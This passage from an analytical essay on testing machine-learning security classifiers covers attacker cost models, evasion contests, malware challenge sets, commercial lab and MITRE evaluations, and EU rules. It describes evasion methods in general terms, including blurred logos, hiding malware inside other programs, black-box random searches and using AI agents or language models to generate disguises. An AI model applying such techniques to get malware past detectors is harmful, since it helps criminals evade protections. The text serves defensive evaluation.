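Their description of Facebook's spam defences gives another reason to doubt that criminals copy laboratory attacks. Facebook looks for signs of automation, fake or stolen accounts and unusual activity, and uses the model that examines a post's content as the last line of defence. An attacker who sends hundreds of test posts quickly may trigger the check for automation before learning anything about that model. Blocked attackers usually can't tell which layer blocked them. A suite that lets testers query the content model 500 times without being blocked therefore includes an attack that would be hard to carry out on Facebook. It also omits attacks on the other layers, which a real spammer has to get past.

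### When optimisation becomes the cheapest route

Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, defended the company's priorities in a 2022 Twitter exchange that Apruzzese and colleagues reproduce. He said the expensive part is building a tool that produces varied attacks with no obvious common marks, not optimising an attack. He bet that Sophos would block most published attacks within hours if criminals used them on a large scale, forcing the attackers to rewrite their tools. Before Berlin joined the exchange, Battista Biggio had argued that automated searches could still find blind spots in complex products. Apruzzese and colleagues think both had a point, since Berlin was talking about mass attacks and much of the research concerns subtle ones.

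Berlin's argument can be written as a cost per successful file,

c = F/n + v,

where F is the cost of building the tool, n is the number of files it gets past the detector before the vendor blocks it, and v is the running cost of each success. Suppose a tool costs $20,000 to build and $1 per success to run, while simple tricks cost $50 per success. If the vendor blocks the tool after 100 files, each success costs $201 and the attacker will stay with simple tricks. If the tool gets 1,000 files through, the cost falls to $21 and optimisation becomes the cheaper method.

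When presenting their paper in 2023, Apruzzese and colleagues said that a real attacker chooses the cheaper strategy. This explains why attackers haven't needed gradients, but it also implies that they will turn to optimisation once it costs less than the alternatives. Better defences against simple tricks would push them in that direction by making those tricks fail more often, and free tools would do so by making optimisation cheaper. Demetrio and colleagues point out that optimisers let attackers alter malware automatically and on a large scale. An attack may therefore be unused today only because something easier still works.

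An attacker can also optimise without computing a gradient. Nasr and colleagues, who attacked Gmail's file-type model, respond to the claim that real attackers don't use gradients by describing one who tries random changes and keeps the best. Apart from the random changes, this search is much like their own. Evidence that criminals don't use gradients is therefore a reason to give white-box attacks less weight in a suite, but it has little bearing on black-box searches.

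### What practitioners report

Surveys of companies suggest that attacks on machine learning are uncommon, or at least that companies seldom notice them. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), a survey of practitioners, concludes that such attacks are less common than other security incidents. But *Mental Models of Adversarial Machine Learning* (2021), based on 15 interviews, found evidence of semi-automated fraud against deployed systems. This fraud is closer to the simple tricks on the phishing pages than to a laboratory attack.

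These answers are better evidence of what companies worry about than of how often they are attacked. Kumar and colleagues surveyed 28 organisations for *Adversarial Machine Learning*, and one respondent called the threat "futuristic". They also found that most security engineers had no way to detect or respond to attacks on machine-learning systems, so attacks could have gone unreported. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) states that such attacks happen significantly more often than many practitioners realise. The respondents also included companies outside the security industry, such as a financial technology firm. Fewer people have a motive to attack its model than to attack an antivirus product, so even if incidents are rare across all industries, they could be much more common for security classifiers.

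### Evasion contests

Successful attacks are easier to see in contests because the organisers receive every entry, including those that the detectors miss. In a 2021 contest described by Apruzzese and colleagues, participants tried to get ten phishing pages past seven detectors by altering the pages' code without changing the pages' appearance. They could see each detector's numerical score and send unlimited queries, but ties went to the team that sent the fewest. Four teams got all ten pages past all seven detectors.

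| Place | Queries | First submission | Last submission |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 320 | Day 31 | Day 42 |
| 2 | 343 | Day 31 | Day 41 |
| 3 | 608 | Day 5 | Day 12 |
| 4 | 9,982 | Day 17 | Day 42 |

The winners, two scientists from the security company Kaspersky, relied on detailed knowledge of how web pages work. So did the third-placed contestant, who worked alone. The fourth team probably automated its attack. The number of queries is a misleading measure of effort here, because the third-placed contestant used almost twice as many as the winners but finished a month earlier. Apruzzese and colleagues estimate that the winners put in several times as much work as the third-placed contestant. The estimate is rough, because they infer it from calendar dates and nobody recorded the hours.

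The contest's scoring rule also influenced the methods. The winners considered training a copy of the detectors and attacking that, but training a copy takes many queries, and they said they dropped the idea after seeing how few the leader had used. Under a different scoring rule, they might have chosen an optimised attack. The contest therefore shows that experts can succeed without optimised attacks, but not that they would always do without them.

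A malware contest in 2020 had separate rounds for defenders and attackers. Defenders submitted detectors that had to catch at least 90% of ordinary malware with a false positive rate of at most 1%. Attackers then received 50 malicious programs to disguise. The winning detector, by Quiring and colleagues, included a layer designed to recognise attackers probing it with queries. The detector stopped 77% of the malware submitted in the attack round. The winning attackers, Ceschin and colleagues, got all 50 of their programs past every detector, including that one, by hiding the malware inside other programs, a simple and already known technique.

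The same detector stopped 77% of all the attackers' files but none of the winning team's. A suite made from typical contest entries would have given it a respectable score and understated the threat from the best team. One successful contest entry proves that an attack missing from the suite is possible. Contest results are weaker evidence of which attacks criminals use, because contestants follow the organisers' rules and face no penalty for being caught.

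### Malware that every scanner missed at first

EMBER2024's challenge set contains 6,315 malicious files that were in circulation and that every product on VirusTotal missed at first. Joyce and colleagues tested their tree model on these files together with the 303,000 benign files from their ordinary test set.

The area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises how well a detector finds malware while keeping its alarms correct, fell from 0.997 on the ordinary test set to 0.572 on the challenge mixture. Part of that drop occurs because only about 2% of the files in the challenge mixture are malicious, compared with half of the ordinary test files. At the threshold where the model catches 94.48% of ordinary malware and raises false alarms on 1% of benign files, about 99% of its alarms on the ordinary set are correct. If that set had the same benign files but only 6,315 malicious ones,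 all equally easy to detect, about 66% of the alarms would be correct.

Another experiment by Joyce and colleagues helps separate the two effects. They tested the model on 2,709 files from malware families absent from its training data, mixed with the same benign files. Malware made up an even smaller share of this mixture, yet the model scored 0.899. The challenge files must therefore be much harder to detect than ordinary malware, and harder than malware from these new families. The difference also shows up in a measure that doesn't depend on the share of malware. The model ranked a random benign file above a random malicious one 0.3% of the time on the ordinary set and 4.6% of the time with the challenge files, about 15 times as often.

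The set is useful because criminals, not researchers, produced most of its files, and because those files got past many products before anyone recognised them. But it doesn't show how they did so. Some malware writers may have tested their files against scanners, while others may just have written something new. The set also omits files that no product ever detects, which are the most successful malware, and files that nobody uploaded to VirusTotal.

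### Recent evidence and the use of AI

More recent field data come from PyPI, the public library of Python code. *One Detector Fits All* (2025) found that a set of laboratory disguises was very effective at getting malicious packages past existing detectors. But training a detector on disguised packages only slightly improved its results on PyPI's live feed, and the paper infers that current malicious packages make limited use of these disguises. This is probably the clearest example of effective attacks that few criminals use, although the results would not include malicious packages that every version of the detector missed.

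AI could change this by making disguises cheaper. In the tests described earlier, an AI agent broke image defences for roughly $4 each. A criminal could also have a language model rewrite a program or phishing page many times without studying the detector. The field studies above don't show whether criminals use AI in either way. The phishing pages and contest entries date from 2020 to 2022, before such agents existed. The PyPI result covers which disguises packages contain, but a disguise may look the same whether a person or an AI model wrote it.

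Finished files are therefore unlikely to provide the answer. Investigators sometimes recover an attacker's tools, and AI companies can see requests made through their own services, but not those sent to a model that a criminal runs privately. Even a confirmed case of AI use would not show that the suite needs a new class of attack, because an attacker may use AI to save time without producing anything harder to detect. To find out, testers would have to run AI-made and older variants of the same malware against the same detectors.

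### What a suite can take from field data

Field data are most useful for finding attacks that a suite omits. If criminals blur logos and the suite has no blurred logos, the designer should add some. The website for *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* offers screenshots of the 100 phishing pages, and data and entries from the 2021 contest. Designers should use these to identify classes of attack and generate new examples, since vendors can train on the published ones. Designers could also collect messages that users report after every filter has missed them, which would reduce the bias towards attacks that the filters caught.

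Field data are less useful for deciding which attacks to remove from a suite, since an attack may be missing from the record only because nobody detected it. It is safer to keep laboratory attacks in the suite and report their results separately. A buyer could then see, for example, that detector A does better against current attacks and detector B does better against laboratory attacks, and decide which matters more.

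Some designers may want to weight each class of attack by how common it is:

D = Σₖ pₖdₖ,

where pₖ is the share of attacks in class k and dₖ is the detection rate for that class. Suppose blurred logos make up 95% of attacks and a product catches 99% of them, while another trick makes up 5% and the product catches 20%. The weighted score is about 95%. But attackers who notice that blurring fails have every reason to switch to the other trick, and if they all do, the detection rate falls to 20% without any change to the product.

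Gilmer and colleagues explain the underlying problem in terms of who moves first. If attackers commit to a method that doesn't depend on the defender's model, the defender can collect examples and train on them. A suite built from past attacks gives the defender this advantage. In practice, the vendor releases its product first and attackers respond to it. The phishing pages from July 2022 show what worked against that month's detectors, but once a detector can read a blurred logo, phishers have a reason to try something those pages don't include.

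## Who tests security products, and what the rules require

Laboratories were certifying antivirus products long before those products relied on machine learning. In 1995 Joe Wells started the WildList, a list of viruses that people had reported spreading among ordinary users. By 2004, according to Christodorescu and Jha, established certifiers such as ICSA, Checkmark and Virus Bulletin required a scanner to detect every virus on the current list and at least 90% of "zoo" malware. Zoo malware meant known samples that weren't spreading, some of which had never left a laboratory.

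A vendor could pass by collecting the listed viruses and writing a signature for each one. A pass therefore showed that the vendor kept its signatures up to date, which buyers needed to know. It didn't show whether the scanner could detect disguised versions of the same viruses, which the three scanners that Christodorescu and Jha tested often missed, and it showed little about whether the scanner could detect new malware. Retrospective testing, which runs an old version of a scanner against malware that appeared later, measures detection of new malware but not of disguised versions of known viruses.

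### What the laboratories test now

Tests of business products now mostly cover a whole intrusion instead of checking a folder of files. AV-Comparatives, an Austrian laboratory, began its latest Endpoint Prevention and Response test in May 2026 (an endpoint is a computer or other device on a company's network). According to AV-Comparatives' *Toughest Test Yet* (2026), 14 products each faced 50 attacks that began with phishing, then gained higher privileges, spread to other machines and stole data. Eleven products reached the 92% needed for the top certificate.

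AV-Comparatives built some of the attack tools with AI assistance, and its chief executive concluded that strong protection against such tools already exists. That conclusion is fair for the tools in the test, but the laboratory doesn't describe using a product's own answers to search for a file the product will miss, which is a different kind of attack.

Another of its tests examines what a product reports during an attack. AV-Comparatives (2026) turned off blocking in the products, ran a 14-stage intrusion, and recorded whether each stage produced an immediate alert or only data that an analyst would have to search. It also performed harmless administrative tasks to see which products raised needless alerts. Nine products earned a certificate in May 2026.

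SE Labs, a British laboratory, publishes results for each product, but the results barely differ. In its *Security Evaluation Test Report* (2026), which covers April to June, six business products scored between 96% and 100% for protection and 100% for leaving legitimate software alone. All six received the highest award. The products may be that good against these attacks, but a buyer can't use the award to choose between them.

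SE Labs has since started a more demanding programme called PIVOT. Poireault (2026), in *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Turn to New UK Testing Program*, reports that SE Labs staff impersonate known criminal and state-backed groups and track whether the product notices each attack, interrupts it or lets it continue. Testing began in July and was due to end in October, with results expected in January 2027. The human attackers could in principle notice a weakness and change course, but PIVOT's stated purpose is to replicate the methods of known groups rather than to study each product's model and design an attack for it.

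The Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO), an association of vendors and testers, has a standard for how tests are run. Under it, AMTSO asks testers to publish a plan, notify the vendors and give them a chance to comment. AMTSO then lists the tests publicly. Its *SE Labs Q1 2026 Endpoint Protection* (2026), for example, gives the laboratory, an identification number, the platform, the vendors and the publication date. These rules make a test easier to scrutinise, but the laboratory still chooses the attacks, and a test can follow every rule without including an evasion attack on a learned model.

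The testing laboratories measure complete products under realistic conditions, which academic benchmarks seldom do. But the laboratories don't describe any attacks optimised against the target, which leaves a large gap in public testing. Vendors may run such attacks privately.

### MITRE's evaluations

MITRE's ATT&CK Evaluations programme is the closest thing to a standard attack suite for commercial products. It is named after ATT&CK, MITRE's public catalogue of attackers' methods. Trifiletti's *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations* describes how the team builds a round. Analysts choose a real group of attackers and break its known intrusions into steps. Developers then write tools that reproduce those steps on a simulated company network, and other specialists work out what a product should detect at each step.

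Every participating product faces the same steps, so the procedure is repeatable and well documented. It resembles a fixed sample set for testing a classifier, except that the samples are actions instead of files. It tests whether a product recognises an attacker's known methods, but not how little the attacker would have to change them to avoid recognition.

The 2025 round imitated Scattered Spider, a criminal group that breaks into cloud services, and Mustang Panda, a Chinese espionage group. Eleven vendors took part, and MITRE (2025) released the results that December. MITRE publishes what each product reported at each step but gives no scores or rankings, so readers have to tally the results themselves.

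IT-Administrator's *EDR und XDR*, an article for German IT managers, counts only alerts that explain what the attacker was doing and that appeared without a change of settings during the test. On that basis, three products detected 89 or 90 of the 90 steps with no false alarms. The median total was 33 and the lowest was ten. One product reported 23 of the 28 steps in the Mustang Panda scenario but none of the 62 in the Scattered Spider scenario, a difference between kinds of attack that its total of 23 would not have shown.

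Under the strict count, the 11 products also raised 40 false alarms, spread very unevenly, and one of the better detectors raised 12 of them. MITRE measures false alarms by mixing harmless actions into the scenarios, which it has done only since 2024. Those actions are a small selection, so the total can't be converted into a false positive rate.

### Tuning, disputes and withdrawals

IT-Administrator calls MITRE's evaluation an open-book test. MITRE names the attacker group months in advance, lists the methods in its public catalogue, and lets vendors adjust their products during the test as long as the results record the change. An employee of Exabeam, another vendor, has described a "MITRE mode", a configuration that nobody would use in normal operation. A competitor's marketing isn't a neutral source, but CrowdStrike has also written that vendors can tune their systems beforehand and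 readjust them during the test.

Leaving out detections that needed a change during the test removes only part of the effect of tuning, because a vendor that spent three months preparing for Scattered Spider could tune its product beforehand and change nothing during the test. To measure the full effect, a tester would have to run the product as customers receive it and then the vendor's preferred version. If detection were 60% in the first run and 90% in the second, a buyer without specialist staff should expect a rate closer to 60%.

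Vendors can also turn results without scores into advertisements. CrowdStrike (2025) announced 100% detection, 100% protection and no false positives in the 2025 round. A Forrester analyst quoted by SecurityWeek warned that a vendor claiming 100% is probably showing only favourable results, using unrealistic settings or treating the exercise as a competition. The warning is sensible but doesn't prove that any one vendor did so, since three products came within one step of a perfect total even under IT-Administrator's strict count. Even an accurately reported perfect result may cover only two scenarios that the vendor knew to expect.

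Participation in MITRE's ATT&CK Evaluations fell from between 29 and 31 vendors in 2023 (published counts differ) to 19 in 2024 and 11 in 2025. Microsoft, SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks left before the 2025 round. Selvaraj (2025), in *Microsoft's participation in MITRE ATT&CK® Evaluations*, wrote that Microsoft wanted to focus its resources on its own security programme and on new products. SentinelOne (2025) and Palo Alto Networks (2025) gave similar reasons.

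MITRE's chief technology officer, Charles Clancy, accepted that taking part is expensive. He told Infosecurity Magazine (*Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Pull Out of MITRE Evaluations Test*, 2025) that his team tries to make the test harder every year and may have gone too far. A forum where vendors helped set the test's aims had also lapsed. A CrowdStrike engineering director called the evaluations "vendor theater" in which companies spent heavily on publicity instead of security.

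The evidence doesn't establish that the three companies feared bad results. Palo Alto Networks reported perfect detection in the two previous rounds. It has since joined PIVOT and earned both of AV-Comparatives' 2026 certificates, and Microsoft still appears in SE Labs' reports, so neither has given up independent testing. But a vendor that already advertises 100% detection could only match or damage that claim in a harder round with public results. Cost and reputation are both reasons to leave, so the companies' statements may be true but incomplete.

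AV-Comparatives' *EDR-Detection-Validation Certification Test 2026* (2026) shows a way to reduce that risk for vendors. The laboratory lists only the products that earned a certificate and gives the others private feedback. It also withheld the names of the three products that fell short in the 50-attack test. More vendors may enter on these terms, and those that fail still learn something. But buyers can't tell whether a product missing from the list failed or never entered.

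Vendors often pay for tests, which creates another conflict. Cylance, for example, commissioned a test from SE Labs. A laboratory that fails too many customers may lose them, but if it passes everyone, it will eventually lose the trust that makes its certificates worth buying. For PIVOT, SE Labs will let analysts from Gartner and Forrester examine its evidence before publication. This is better than asking buyers to trust the laboratory alone, but both firms also sell services to vendors.

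In 2017 CrowdStrike went to court to stop NSS Labs, the testing firm behind the 2004 manual evaluation of intrusion detectors, from publishing results for its Falcon product. CrowdStrike objected to how NSS had obtained and tested the software, while NSS argued that buyers needed results that vendors couldn't veto. The court refused to block publication, but in a settlement two years later NSS retracted the results and accepted that its testing had been incomplete and the product wrongly configured. NSS had meanwhile sued CrowdStrike, other vendors and AMTSO, alleging that they used AMTSO's standard to shut out testers who wouldn't follow it. It later dropped that case. Vendors need a way to correct faulty tests, but they can also use it to delay or soften unwelcome results.

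### How much of a suite to publish

The argument about secrecy is easier to settle if we treat results and attacks separately. The case for publishing results in full is strong. IT-Administrator could recount the results of the 2025 round, and find the product that missed every cloud step, only because MITRE had released the data for each step. Publication also lets others catch bad arithmetic. In MITRE's 2021 round, for example, one attack step could produce several detections, so dividing detections by steps could give more than 100%.

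Whether to publish the attacks is a harder choice. Vendors can tune their products to a public suite, but they can also reproduce failures, and researchers can find broken attacks. With a secret suite, outsiders can't tell whether a low score reflects a weak product or a faulty test. The NSS dispute shows that this problem occurs in practice.

Publishing another description of a known attack method gives criminals little help, because several attack toolkits are already public. A working file that gets past a named, current product is much more useful to them, and the vendor needs time to respond before anyone else sees the file.

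A reasonable compromise would be for the organisers to publish the threat model, the classes of attack, the scoring code and examples before the test, but keep the test files and at least one class of attack private. Outside reviewers could check the private part under a confidentiality agreement. After vendors had fixed the flaws, the organisers could publish the private attacks and replace them for the next round. Results from different rounds would then be hard to compare, as MITRE's already are, so the organisers should repeat some old attacks each time.

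SE Labs ran the PIVOT pilot privately and took feedback from the vendors. This is a sensible way to find faults in a new test, provided the vendors aren't also allowed to remove the attacks they find hardest.

### Grading the attacker

Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of IT products, rates how strong an attacker a product can resist. Evaluators look for weaknesses and try to exploit them, then score what each attack requires on five factors and add up the points. The table shows the two ends of each factor's scale in the scheme's general evaluation method.

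| Factor | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Time | A day or less: 0 | More than six months: 19 |
| Expertise | Layperson: 0 | Several kinds of expert: 8 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public information: 0 | Critical information known to very few people: 11 |
| Access to the product | Unlimited: 0 | Difficult: 10 |
| Equipment | Standard: 0 | Several kinds of custom-made equipment: 9 |

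An attack scoring below 10 needs only "basic" attack potential. A score of 10 to 13 is "enhanced-basic", 14 to 19 "moderate", 20 to 24 "high", and anything above that "beyond high". A product can be certified as resisting attackers of a given strength only if the evaluators find no weakness that such an attacker could exploit.

This scoring comes closer to measuring effort than counting altered bytes does. Suppose an expert (6 points) spends up to a month (4) with specialised tools (4) studying a malware detector that anyone can buy, using only public information. The attack scores 14, which rates as moderate. An attacker who runs a free toolkit for an afternoon might score only 3, for having some proficiency. Testers who used only toolkits could then report resistance to weak attackers without implying more.

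The points are still a convention based on expert judgement, and they don't prove that a month of work is worth the same as a set of specialised tools. The score can also drop from 14 to zero once the expert publishes the finished method, because a layperson may then be able to repeat it within a day. Skylight's attack on Cylance followed that pattern. Evaluators of smart cards score the discovery of an attack and its later use separately, then add the two scores. Testers of security classifiers could report the two side by side, because a criminal may need only the second. AI agents that make attacks easier to find would also lower the time and expertise required, so old grades would need review.

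The Common Criteria pass rule suits classifiers less well, because a single exploitable flaw can fail a product, and nearly every malware detector misses some files even without an attack. A grade for classifiers would have to include a detection rate, measured at a fixed false positive rate. For example, a detector might catch 95% of malicious files from basic attackers, 70% from enhanced-basic attackers and 20% from moderate ones. Plotting these rates would give a security evaluation curve with attacker effort, instead of bytes, on the horizontal axis.

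Certification also applies to one version of a product, but vendors retrain detectors frequently. Testers could rerun the automated attacks after each update and bring back human experts at longer intervals or after a major redesign. Human experts are worth keeping because a fixed suite lacks attacks tailored to the product's defences. Common Criteria evaluators' work includes such attacks at the higher levels, where they are expected to study the product.

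### What European law asks for

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure to an appropriate level. Its fifth paragraph, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, requires measures "where appropriate" against several kinds of attack, including poisoned training data and inputs designed to cause a mistake ("adversarial examples" or "model evasion"). Article 15 doesn't prescribe a test for these attacks. Article 9 requires providers to test high-risk systems before sale against metrics chosen in advance, but it doesn't list any attacks.

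The Act could still lead to a standard attack suite. The second paragraph of *Article 15*, as given on artificialintelligenceact.eu, directs the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks with measurement bodies and others. This is much weaker than requiring vendors to pass a benchmark.

Most security classifiers probably fall outside Article 15 anyway, because they aren't high-risk systems under the Act. AI used as a safety component of critical infrastructure is high-risk, but ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 55 Classification of high-risk AI systems in critical infrastructure* says that components used solely for cybersecurity should not qualify. An intrusion detector protecting a power company's network would therefore not become high-risk on that ground. Recitals guide the interpretation of a law and are not themselves rules, though this one is unusually direct.

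It is less clear whether AI security components in connected devices count as high-risk. Digital Watch's *AI cybersecurity in devices deemed high-risk by European Commission* reported that, according to a Commission document, AI-based cybersecurity components in internet-connected equipment were expected to count as high-risk. The EU then amended the Act in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which narrows "safety function" to preventing or reducing risks to the health and safety of people or property. A malware detector meant to protect data would be hard to fit into that definition, but one meant to stop an attacker from taking control of dangerous machinery might fit.

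The amendment also delayed the high-risk obligations, partly because the technical standards were late. The obligations now apply from December 2, 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as critical infrastructure, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products covered by existing EU safety law. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) stresses that these dates won't move automatically if the standards are late again. Systems on sale by the relevant date generally come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. If a vendor retrains its detector every month, somebody will have to decide when an update counts as a significant change.

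Another EU law, the Cyber Resilience Act, covers security products more directly. It lists antivirus software and intrusion detection systems as "important products", whether or not they use machine learning. It requires manufacturers to test their products' security regularly, but doesn't specify evasion attacks on a model. According to the European Commission's *Recital 77*, compliance with the Cyber Resilience Act can demonstrate that a high-risk AI system covered by both laws meets the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements.

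### Standards and guidance

Harmonised standards will matter more to vendors of high-risk systems than the general wording of Article 15. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) explains that once the EU lists these standards in its Official Journal, providers that follow them are presumed to meet the corresponding legal duties. In July 2026 the standardisation committee still needed time to publish the standards. If the cybersecurity standard names a fixed set of attacks, providers will have a strong reason to optimise for those attacks, since passing would bring a legal benefit as well as a good score.

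ETSI, a European standards body, has published EN 304 223, which sets baseline security requirements for AI models and systems. The standard requires developers to test systems as part of a security assessment before release and recommends using independent testers with relevant skills. It is broad enough to cover a machine-learning malware detector, but it leaves the choice of attacks to the developer and tester.

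A test of the model alone may also be too narrow. The European Commission's *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence in the AI Act*, guidance on the Act as first proposed, says that the cybersecurity requirement applies to the whole AI system. This is consistent with the evidence from Gmail, where the weak component was the one that routed files to scanners.

NIST's 2025 taxonomy of attacks on machine learning includes malware and intrusion detectors among its examples. It gives testers a common vocabulary and describes known defences and their limits. The guidance is voluntary and sets no required test or pass mark.

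| Text | Covers security classifiers? | Requires attack testing? | Names a suite? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 15 | Only if high-risk, which most probably aren't | Requires measures against evasion where appropriate, but no particular test | No |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Yes, as part of security products | Requires regular security testing, but not specifically evasion attacks | No |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Yes, as AI systems | Requires security testing, with the attacks left open | No |
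| NIST taxonomy | Yes, among its examples | No | No |

A buyer who wants evidence about evasion therefore has to ask for it. IT-Administrator suggests asking vendors whether they have taken part in any independent test in the past three years, not necessarily MITRE's. This is a practical minimum, and it avoids excluding good products just because their vendors skipped MITRE's test. If a product relies heavily on a learned model, the buyer could also ask who last attacked the model, what access and how much time they had, and whether they tested the version now on sale.
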